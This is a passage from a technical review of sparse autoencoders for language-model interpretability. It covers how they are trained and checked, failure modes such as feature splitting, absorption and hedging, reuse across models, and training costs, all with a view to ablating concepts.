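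Other teams have trained SAEs on a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, chose a layer in the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 because they wanted one that held many concepts but had not yet specialised in predicting the next token. An experimenter with an SAE at only one layer cannot repeat the ablation at the others.

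The next step is to run the model over a large body of text and record its activations. For the base models, McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. For the chat versions, they took users' prompts from two public collections, had Gemma answer them, and continued training the existing SAEs on the resulting conversations.

The activations then need rescaling. Their typical length varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a sparsity penalty that suits one layer would be far too weak or too strong at another. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1, then rescale the SAE's weights after training to undo this. They also shuffle the activations, since a batch of consecutive tokens would cover only a few texts and topics.

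### Width, L0 and the activation function

Let a = W_enc x + b_enc be the encoder's output before applying σ, the function that sets most latents to zero. Each of the three usual choices of σ has its own loss. The last column shows σ(a) for a = (3, 0.4, −1, 2), with a threshold of 0.5 for JumpReLU and k = 1 for TopK.

| Function | Strength of latent i | Training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | z_i = max(0, a_i) | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m) | (3, 0.4, 0, 2) |
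| TopK | z_i = a_i if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | z_i = a_i if a_i > θ_i, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero z_i) | (3, 0, 0, 2) |

The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent towards zero, as Gao and colleagues point out, so subtracting a latent's contribution can leave part of the concept in the model. Suppose one latent, with activation z and a decoder direction of length one, has to reconstruct a concept of strength s. The loss (s − z)² + λz is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With s = 5 and λ = 1, the activation is 4.5, and subtracting the latent's contribution leaves 0.5 of the concept. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because neither loss includes a penalty that grows with the latent's activation.

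In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the number of active latents changes in whole steps, so its slope with respect to a threshold is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary training would never move the thresholds. McDougall and colleagues use a substitute slope, estimated from activations very close to the threshold. They also replace the count in the loss with the squared difference between the count and a target, which lets them choose the L0 in advance. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others and the average number per token need not be a whole number.

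At every layer, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs come in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with target L0s of 10 and 100. At the four selected layers, the widths go up to about a million for the residual stream, and the target L0s are 10, 50 and 150. Nobody knows in advance which combination will isolate a given concept, which is one reason for releasing so many.

### Training, checking and labelling

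McDougall and colleagues train on batches of 4,096 activations with a learning rate of 0.00007. They raise the sparsity penalty from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps, presumably so that latents can learn useful directions before the penalty starts pushing their strengths to zero. After every update they rescale each decoder direction to length one. Under an L1 penalty, this stops the SAE from avoiding most of the penalty by making a strength tiny and its direction huge, which would give the same reconstruction.

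Many latents stop activating on any input during training. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active over 10 million tokens. In their three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead. The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the second largest, but only about four times as many live ones, some 12 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they did nothing to prevent them. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially read and wrote along the same direction, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

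The two common checks on reconstruction are the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to explain and the rise in the model's prediction error when reconstructions replace the real activations. Gao and colleagues expressed the second in terms of training compute. With their 16-million-latent SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of the quality of the latents themselves.

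Finally, the experimenter has to find the latent for the target concept. McDougall and colleagues have a language model describe each latent, then test the description by giving it to a language model with a shuffled list of passages and asking where the latent is active. Frequently active latents scored slightly worse on this test, and adding a penalty during training removed all latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. An experimenter who already has a contrast set can skip the descriptions and look for the latent that best separates its two groups.

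### Feature splitting

Suppose a model has one direction for punctuation marks and others for what distinguishes a comma from a full stop. An SAE that followed this structure would need two active latents for every comma, but a single comma latent whose direction combines both parts reconstructs the same activation. When an SAE is wide enough to have a latent for each mark, the sparsity penalty therefore favours dropping the general punctuation latent. This is called feature splitting, and it becomes more common as SAEs get wider. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when an SAE's width was doubled, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented anything new.

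Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case of splitting in Google's earlier Gemma Scope suite, for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and tokens that begin with a capital "L". Ablating only one of them would leave half of the concept "begins with L" untouched. They detect such splits by adding latents to a classifier one at a time and checking whether each raises its F1 score (which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds) by more than 0.03.

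Ablating all the parts together avoids missing half the concept but does more damage. Each comma or full-stop latent also contains what is specific to its mark, so ablating them all removes the difference between a comma and a full stop as well as the fact that both are punctuation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the model may use the general category rather than the specific ones. A contrast set avoids this problem because the experimenter decides how general the concept is by choosing the texts.

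A related distortion merges independent concepts. Colours and shapes can combine freely, but one latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Ablating the combined latent to remove red would also remove the triangle, and would leave red squares unchanged.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent remains but does not activate in some cases where a more specific latent does. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the token "short". Another latent, for variants of the word "short", activated instead, and its decoder direction had a small component (a cosine of 0.12) along the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent activated about five times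 as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

Ablating the "short" latent in a prompt that asked for the word's first letter greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct answer. The effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent's direction before ablating the rest, which suggests that this component mattered.

The cause is again the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" is (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" is (0, 1), the activation for "short" is (1, 1). The SAE could reconstruct it with two latents, each of strength 1, or with one latent that points along (0.71, 0.71) with strength 1.41, leaving the general "starts with S" latent off. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has one active latent instead of two and a lower L1 penalty. In a toy model with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues' SAE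 recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

Ablating the general latent in this example has no effect on "short", because the latent is already off, and the model still represents the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" latent too would remove the first-letter information, but also the rest of the information about the word. The failure is hard to notice because the examples that activate the general latent most strongly all fit its label. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

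Absorption damages the gate more than the direction. In the toy model, the general latent's decoder direction still matched the true concept perfectly, but its encoder missed the concept in some cases. Projecting out that decoder direction at every token, as one would with a difference-in-means direction, would therefore remove the concept even where the encoder misses it, as in "short". The experimenter would lose the benefit of a gate but keep the purer direction.

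### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts, it mixes correlated concepts into the latents it has. The reconstruction term of the loss causes this mixing.

In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent, which reads and writes along the same direction. Two perpendicular concepts each have strength 1, and the second never occurs without the first. The first occurs alone in 30% of activations and with the second in 10%. A latent that points exactly at the first concept reconstructs it perfectly when it occurs alone but misses the second concept when both occur, so its average squared error is 0.1. A latent that points along (0.96, 0.29), mostly toward the first concept and partly toward the second, does slightly worse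 when the first occurs alone and much better when both occur. Its average squared error is 0.07, the lowest possible without a sparsity penalty, so training settles on this mixture. In their simulations of such nested concepts, a stronger sparsity penalty didn't help.

Ablating this latent turns (1, 0) into about (0.08, −0.28) and (1, 1) into about (−0.19, 0.64). This removes most of the first concept, but it also removes over a third of the second where both are present and adds a negative amount of the second where it was absent. A difference-in-means direction computed from the same unbalanced data would be (0.97, 0.24), which is slightly less contaminated. An SAE of this kind therefore has the same contamination it is supposed to correct. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent has a negative component of the second concept instead.

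Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a real model by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, adding 64 latents to each, and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new one's by more than chance. This happened at every width from 128 to 65,536, but the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, training with a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages removed a component from an existing latent for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

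### A wrongly set L0

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix concepts if too few of them can be active at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five concepts, with an average of two active at a time. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five directions exactly. When they started the SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, four of the latents acquired a component of the fifth concept, which was correlated with the concepts those latents represented.

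A larger toy model, with 50 concepts and an average of 11 active, shows why. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that contained the true directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that whenever the L0 is below the true value, a small step from the correct dictionary towards a mixed one lowers the expected error. Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, so they would reject the correct dictionary.

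An L0 that is too high also mixes concepts, but in the toy model many latents remained correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected all of them. SAEs recovered when L0 started too high and was lowered to the right value during training, but kept many wrong latents when it started too low and was raised.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, classifiers limited to a few latents worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the highest target among the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs above is 150, though the best value for Gemma 3 may differ. There may be no single correct L0 for a whole SAE. In the study of first letters, the cleanest latents appeared at L0s of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best value varied by letter.

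Ablating a concept with such an SAE has the same side effects as ablating a hedged latent, but spread over more concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two almost never occur together. If that component is −0.1 and the latent has a strength of 5, ablating the latent adds 0.5 of the Harry Potter concept to the model's representation of a passage about French poetry. They suspect that mixtures like this explain some of the poor results of steering with SAEs.

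### Concepts that get no latent

Rare concepts may be missing from the dictionary. Training assigns latents first to the concepts that reduce the loss most, and a rare concept hardly affects the loss. Templeton and colleagues estimated that if a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of training text, an SAE needs on the order of a billion live latents before one represents that concept alone. By the same rule, their largest SAE, with 12 million live latents, would have separate latents only for concepts that occur at least once in about 12 million tokens.

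Wider SAEs also need more training text. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so doubling the width required about 57% more tokens. They trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear only about 40 times.

Making an SAE wider does not help if the concept never appears in the training text. An SAE trained only on web pages gets no training signal for something the model represents only in conversation, which is why McDougall and colleagues continued training on chats. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that SAEs trained on broad text often miss the concepts that a specialised task depends on.

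When a concept has no latent of its own, its contribution ends up in the reconstruction error, which ablation leaves in the model, or in the latents of broader concepts. If the target is one rare metabolic disorder, for example, ablating a latent for metabolic diseases damages everything else that latent covers. A difference-in-means direction doesn't depend on how often the concept occurs in a corpus. If the model represents the disorder at all, an experimenter can write a few dozen passages about it and use them to compute the direction.

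### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues tackle splitting and absorption by training several nested SAEs at once, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, so must the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²

where x̂_i is the reconstruction from the first m_i latents. (There is also a small extra term in the loss.) In the "short" example, suppose the innermost SAE contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent is active on (1, 1), the innermost error is 1, and if it is silent, the error is 2. The hole that used to save a latent now has a cost.

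In a toy model with nested concepts, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the concepts with only slight mixing. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and were better at erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. As width increased, their performance often held steady or improved, while that of other SAEs declined.

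However, the inner SAEs are very narrow, and narrowness causes hedging. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues found that the two errors push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel if the inner losses are weighted correctly. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768 and gave each level about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This outperformed ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including one that tests whether ablating latents impairs only the target concept. Higher weights on the inner levels did better on a similar measure, which ablates latents to remove a misleading correlation, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the disagreement. Google used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether it resolves feature splitting.

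Two newer methods change the loss in other ways. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that breaking up patterns of co-occurring words during training reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty treating each activation separately. It adds a loss term that encourages the SAE to use the same latents consistently across a batch, which reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse.

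### A short end-to-end finetune

Ordinary training treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the model's output. End-to-end training also compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, but it requires running the language model at every step and rules out shuffling. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) used end-to-end training only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in prediction error caused by the SAE by 20 to 50%, usually matching or beating full end-to-end training, though it did worse for very sparse SAEs with 20 active latents.

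The benefit for ablation is less clear. Poor reconstruction doesn't directly harm an ablation that adds the reconstruction error back, so finetuning would help only if it moved more of the target concept out of the error and into the right latent. In Karvonen's tests on ReLU SAEs, finetuning improved scores for changing one fact about a city while preserving others, but lowered scores for removing a misleading correlation by ablating latents.

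### Training on one domain

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens of web text might occur once in a hundred thousand tokens of medical text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an SAE trained on the medical text would then need only about a hundred thousand live latents to isolate it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on medical text clearly outperformed those trained on broad text. They left less of the activations' linear structure unexplained, their latents corresponded better to clinical concepts, and steering with them was more precise.

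Training an SAE only on medical text makes ablation riskier, because the SAE has not been trained to distinguish its concepts from anything outside medicine. A latent for a drug might also activate on unrelated words in a recipe, and ablating it would then change how the model processes the recipe too. One way to avoid this is to keep a general SAE and train a small second one on the part of the medical activations that the first fails to reconstruct.

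### Training with a label

Instead of searching a finished dictionary, one can assign the concept to a latent in advance. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, train an SAE with the loss

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² + CE(sigmoid(a₀), y)

where a₀ is the encoder's output for the first latent, y is the concept's label, and CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the sigmoid of a₀ is close to the label. Every token gets the label of its whole text. They trained SAEs of 24,576 latents on the output of one MLP in Llama-3-8B, for toxicity, unsafe content and Shakespearean style.

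The labelled latent detected its concept much better than any latent in an ordinary SAE. Härle and colleagues built decision trees that classified texts by the strengths of latents, and the trees needed up to 98% fewer branching points to reach an F1 score of 0.9 than they did with an ordinary SAE. Multiplying the toxicity latent by a large negative number made the model's continuations about 15% less toxic on average, and up to 30% less after highly toxic prompts, with little change on standard benchmarks. Doing the same with an ordinary SAE made the model produce nonsense.

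This guarantees that the concept has a latent, but not that the latent is pure or holds all of the concept. The label term trains a₀ to predict y, so a₀ may learn a confounder that accompanies the concept in the labelled texts, as can happen with an unbalanced contrast set. The other latents can also encode toxicity, since nothing in the loss prevents it and 2,048 of them are active on each token. Härle and colleagues pushed the latent to extreme values and did not report setting it to zero, so their results are more about steering than ablation. Their method needs labels as well as training, and they compared it with an ordinary SAE but not with a difference-in-means direction computed from the same labels.

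## Can a dictionary trained on one model be used on another?

This training has to be repeated for each new model unless an existing SAE can be reused. An SAE trained on another model might be enough for a clean ablation. Researchers have tried moving SAEs from base models to their chat versions, from text models to models that also take images, from small models to larger ones, and between unrelated model families. Most of them checked only whether the SAE still reconstructs activations.

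### Why activation spaces do not line up

Models differ in the size of their activations. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses four open-weight models of between one and two billion parameters. Activations in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 have 2,048 numbers, while those in Gemma 3 have 1,152, so a decoder direction from any of the first three models cannot be subtracted from a Gemma 3 activation.

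Having activation vectors of the same size would not be enough for a dictionary to transfer between models, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties a concept to a particular direction. Suppose two models are identical except that the second one's activation space is rotated by 90 degrees. If French points along (0.6, 0.8) in the first model, it points along (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. The projection of the second model's French direction onto the first's is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so a latent that detects French along the first direction stays off in the second model, and ablating it does nothing.

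Typical activation lengths in the four models vary by a factor of about a thousand, so a threshold that suits one model would leave a latent always on or always off in another. The models also split text into different tokens, so to compare them, Ognev and colleagues had to extend each model's window of tokens until all four windows covered the same text.

A learned map can correct for all of this if both models arrange the same concepts in a similar way, but some pairs of models don't. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then tested whether the mapped activation could identify the matching text among 4,096. Each candidate succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues continued with only the successful ones.

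Reusing a dictionary is much easier when the second model is a finetuned version of the first. Finetuning usually changes the weights only a little, so most concepts should stay near their old directions and no map between the two models is needed.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The usual way to test whether an SAE transfers is to measure how much its reconstructions raise the new model's prediction error. An SAE can pass this test and still be useless for ablation.

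Suppose a base model represents French along (1, 0) and fiction along (0, 1), and its SAE has a latent for each. Finetuning moves French to (0.8, 0.6). A nonfiction French text, with French at strength 5, now has the activation (4, 3). The old SAE reconstructs this perfectly, with 4 from the French latent and 3 from the fiction latent. Ablating the French latent leaves (0, 3), which still has a component of 1.8 along the new French direction, or 36% of the original. Ablating the fiction latent would also damage French, because that latent is now active on French text that isn't fiction.

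An SAE trained on one model might reconstruct another model's activations poorly overall and still have a usable latent for the target concept, because ablation subtracts only that latent's contribution.

### From a base model to its chat version

Mistral-7B is a favourable case for transfer. The chat version's prediction loss on ordinary text rises from 1.70 to 1.80 with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base model, and to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat version itself. The base-model SAE explains less of the variance (61% compared with 69%) and uses more latents per token (126 compared with 101), as one would expect if some concepts had moved and several old latents were now needed in place of one, as in the French example. Transfer in the other direction is worse. The base model's loss rises from 1.51 to 1.79 with the chat SAE, and to 1.63 with its own.

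These figures leave out activation vectors of unusual length, such as those on the token that marks the start of a text. Such activations make up less than 1% of the total, but the transferred SAEs failed on them, and the errors spread through later computations. Transfer also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual, though comparisons of individual latents suggested that some still transferred.

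In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with a suite of SAEs trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They fed 4,000 chat histories to the instruction-tuned version and tried 64 SAEs, two widths at each of the 32 layers. Only the two at the last layer did clearly worse on the tuned model than on the base model. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions from one of the wide SAEs at layer 15 raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the tuned one. He, Shu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show a better fit, since predicting chat text may be more robust to errors in the activations.

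Google finetuned the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 from the base-model SAEs, which is a compromise between reusing an SAE and training a new one. The extra training lets the SAE adjust to directions that moved between the base and chat models.

Another option is the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the base and finetuned models at once, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines. Each latent has one direction in the base model and another in the finetuned model. Comparing the two directions shows which concepts shifted or emerged during finetuning, and a borrowed base SAE is least reliable for those concepts.

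The base-to-chat figures above make it plausible that a base SAE would work for a common concept that finetuning hardly affects, such as French. They can't confirm this for any particular concept, because they average over all concepts and none of them comes from an ablation.

### From a text model to one that takes images

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, did test ablation, but only after training the dictionaries further. They studied three models built by adding image input to a language model: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. For each, they took a public SAE suite for the original language model and continued training it on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. They used the version trained only on text-token activations, which had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original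 dictionary.

Because each latent kept its number during this training, they could compare its direction before and after. They used the comparison to find latents for spatial relations, such as "left of" or "behind", in three steps:

1. Keep latents whose decoder direction rotated a lot (the quarter with the lowest cosine to the original) and that are active on image questions. Between 5% and 20% of latents passed, depending on the model.
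2. Of these, keep latents that are active more often on spatial questions than on general ones, by at least five percentage points and with an odds ratio of at least 3.
3. Replace the spatial questions with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, and drop any latent that goes quiet. This removes latents that were responding to words like "left" in the question and not to the image.

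In LLaVA-MORE, 711 of about a million latents remained. To ablate one, Batra and colleagues projected its decoder direction out of every layer at all text tokens. This is the same edit as for a difference-in-means direction, so the SAE supplied only the direction, and its encoder did not gate the edit.

Ablating the ten best latents one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 10.11 percentage points on VSR, a set of yes-or-no questions about spatial relations in images. Accuracy on general image questions fell by less than one point. Ablating the top ten spatial latents of a control SAE, trained on the same data from random weights, raised VSR accuracy by an average of 0.22 points, and none of the ten changed it by more than 1.4 points.

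Much of the gap comes from how the latents were chosen, so it is weaker evidence for starting from an existing SAE than it appears. The new SAE had no earlier version to compare with, so Batra and colleagues ranked its latents by odds ratio alone. A latent that is active on every spatial example and on 90% of the others has an infinite odds ratio, although it barely distinguishes the two. The ten they picked were all in one early layer and active on every VSR example. The new SAE may well have contained better spatial latents that this ranking missed. It was also trained only on the 50,000 image-question pairs, whereas the other SAE had first been trained on a large body of text.

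The comparison is also uneven because the paper ranks the ten successful latents by how far accuracy fell, so their average reflects the largest effects. It also scores each latent on questions drawn from the examples that activated it most.

A test of different selection rules on PaliGemma 2 avoids the problem of comparing two dictionaries, since every rule chose from the same SAE:

| How the latents were chosen | Change in spatial accuracy | Change in general accuracy |
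|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, plus the neutral-question check | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, rotated and active on images | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of the criteria | −12.3 | −0.1 |

When latents were chosen only by how much more active they were on spatial questions, removing the resulting directions damaged the whole model. Using all three steps together gave a much cleaner ablation. Here the original SAE was useful for comparison rather than for saving training time.

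Batra and colleagues also ablated the same ten directions in an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, which could already take images but had not been instruction-tuned. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the tuned model. For "right side of", it fell by 2 points instead of 31, and for "behind" and "facing", it rose slightly. They conclude that the tuning introduced or strengthened much of this behaviour. The same dictionary direction can therefore have very different effects in two closely related checkpoints, even when their activations are the same size and in nearly the same basis.

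### From a small model to a larger one

Using a dictionary on a model of a different size requires a map between the two models' activation spaces, even if the models come from the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues trained two affine maps (each a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. They trained the maps to predict each model's activations from the other's and to roughly undo each other.

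To use the small model's SAE on the larger model, one maps an activation down, applies the SAE and maps the result back up. Since the maps are affine, these steps combine into a new SAE for the larger model. If P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, its encoder weights and decoder directions are

W'_enc = P↓W_enc

d'_j = d_j P↑

with matching changes to the biases. The new SAE can only read and write within a subspace that has no more dimensions than the small model. For Gemma-2-2B and its 9-billion-parameter sibling, that means at most 2,304 dimensions. Any part of a concept that the larger model stores outside the subspace is out of reach of an ablation.

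The converted SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. In the Gemma pair, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The converted SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, training from a converted SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than training from scratch.

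How well a latent transfers depends on what it represents. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a latent structural if it stayed active across the versions and semantic if it did not. In GPT-2, structural latents, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Concept ablation usually targets semantic latents, so an experimenter would have to check whether the particular latent transfers.

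The only ablation after transfer involved a single latent. In GPT-2 Small, this latent made a particular attention head attend to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. After converting the SAE to GPT-2 Medium, Chen and colleagues found a head for which removing the latent's contribution reduced attention to the first token, as it had in the small model. But the latent had the opposite effect on another head. The latent therefore kept a known function, among others, but this result does not establish whether ablating a converted latent would remove a concept from the model's writing.

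The same maps can also transfer difference-in-means directions. Chen and colleagues transferred directions for the language of a reply between the two Gemma models, and steering with them worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Transferring a direction has little benefit if one can already run the target model, because computing each direction took only 100 pairs of sentences.

### Across model families

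For *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained one dictionary for three encoders: DINO and CLIP's image encoder, which turn pictures into vectors, and CLIP's text encoder. Each encoder has its own weights into and out of a shared list of latents. For each picture and caption, SPARC adds up each latent's scores across the three encoders and activates the k latents with the highest totals in all three. Another loss term penalizes errors in reconstructing one encoder's activations from the latents computed from another. To test whether a latent represented the same concept in each encoder, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the labels of the images that most activated it in each one. The overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for an earlier shared dictionary.

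The tests of SPARC covered reconstruction, matching concepts and locating objects in pictures, but not ablation, and none of the encoders generates text. SPARC also chooses latents with all the models running, whereas ablation normally involves only one. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on their four language models and then ran Gemma 3 alone, the explained variance fell from 0.63 to 0.25.

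SharedSAE, the paper's own method, is designed for running one model at a time. It scales each model's scores before adding them, so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate the selection of latents. During half of training, it selects the latents for all four models using the scores of a single randomly chosen model. The resulting SAE has 32,768 latents, each with a separate decoder direction for each model. On average, it explained 96.6% as much variance as SAEs trained for each model separately.

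To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues keep the list of latents fixed and train only that model's encoder and decoder. In four trials, they left out one of the original models and added it later. The added encoder and decoder explained 97 to 98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B, which is from an unrelated developer, they explained slightly more than a dedicated SAE.

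Ognev and colleagues also tested the latents' effects by adding 12 of them to each model's activations. At moderate strength, this raised the share of texts that contained the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points with little loss of coherence, while random latents had almost no effect. Latents for broad topics, such as geology, worked in most models, but those that detect particular words, such as the names of months, never did. For a larger set of latents, they compared the 30 tokens that each latent made more likely in different models. The median overlap was only 0.19, though differences in spelling and language between tokenizers lower that figure. They conclude that the latents share meanings across models but have not been shown to have equivalent causal effects. Adding a latent also doesn't test removal, since a model could respond to the added direction and still store the concept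 along others.

Kim and colleagues come closer to reusing an SAE unchanged. They map activations from four models into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and train a single SAE there. Adding a new model only requires fitting a pair of linear maps, and 10,000 matched text positions are enough to do this. They added OLMo-2-7B this way. On the same text, it shared about 24 of its 32 active latents with each of the original models, as many as those models shared with one another.

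Ablation would be less direct in this system because part of the mapping back from the common space is nonlinear, so a latent has no fixed direction in any model's own activations. An experimenter would have to map the common representation back twice, with the latent and without it, and subtract the difference from the original activation. OLMo's activations also have more dimensions than the common space, and mapping them there and back lost about a quarter of their variance (after rescaling). Any part of the target concept in that quarter would remain after ablation. Kim and colleagues checked which latents were active and what they responded to, but did not test removing one.

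Using a dictionary on a model from another family still requires some training on the target model. SharedSAE needs a new encoder and decoder, which amounts to training an SAE whose latents already have labels. The common space approach needs only a pair of linear maps, but nobody has shown that an ablation works through them.

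## What it costs to train and release the dictionaries

Borrowing an SAE from an unrelated model still involves some training, so if a clean ablation requires an SAE, someone has to do some training for nearly every model. Published figures range from 13 minutes on one GPU to a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The SAEs differ in how many layers they cover, how wide they are and how much text they were trained on. Ablating one concept may require much less than a full suite of SAEs.

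### The public suites

Google DeepMind released the first comprehensive open suite of SAEs, for its Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs if versions with different L0s are counted separately. The narrowest SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, were trained on 4 billion tokens, and the widest, with about a million latents, were trained on 16 billion.

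Training the Gemma Scope suite took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 needed about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the suite needed at least 6 × 10²². Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B, which is nearly the same amount. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, it does 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so training the suite would take one H100 about 44,000 hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending, estimates that renting an H100 in 2024 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, typically $2. At $2, the computing comes to about $90,000, which is far beyond most students' budgets but a small expense for Google.

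Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk so that they could train many SAEs on them, which took about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes). Eight billion activations from one site in the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the model over the text again. Training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built shared servers that fed the same data to several training jobs.

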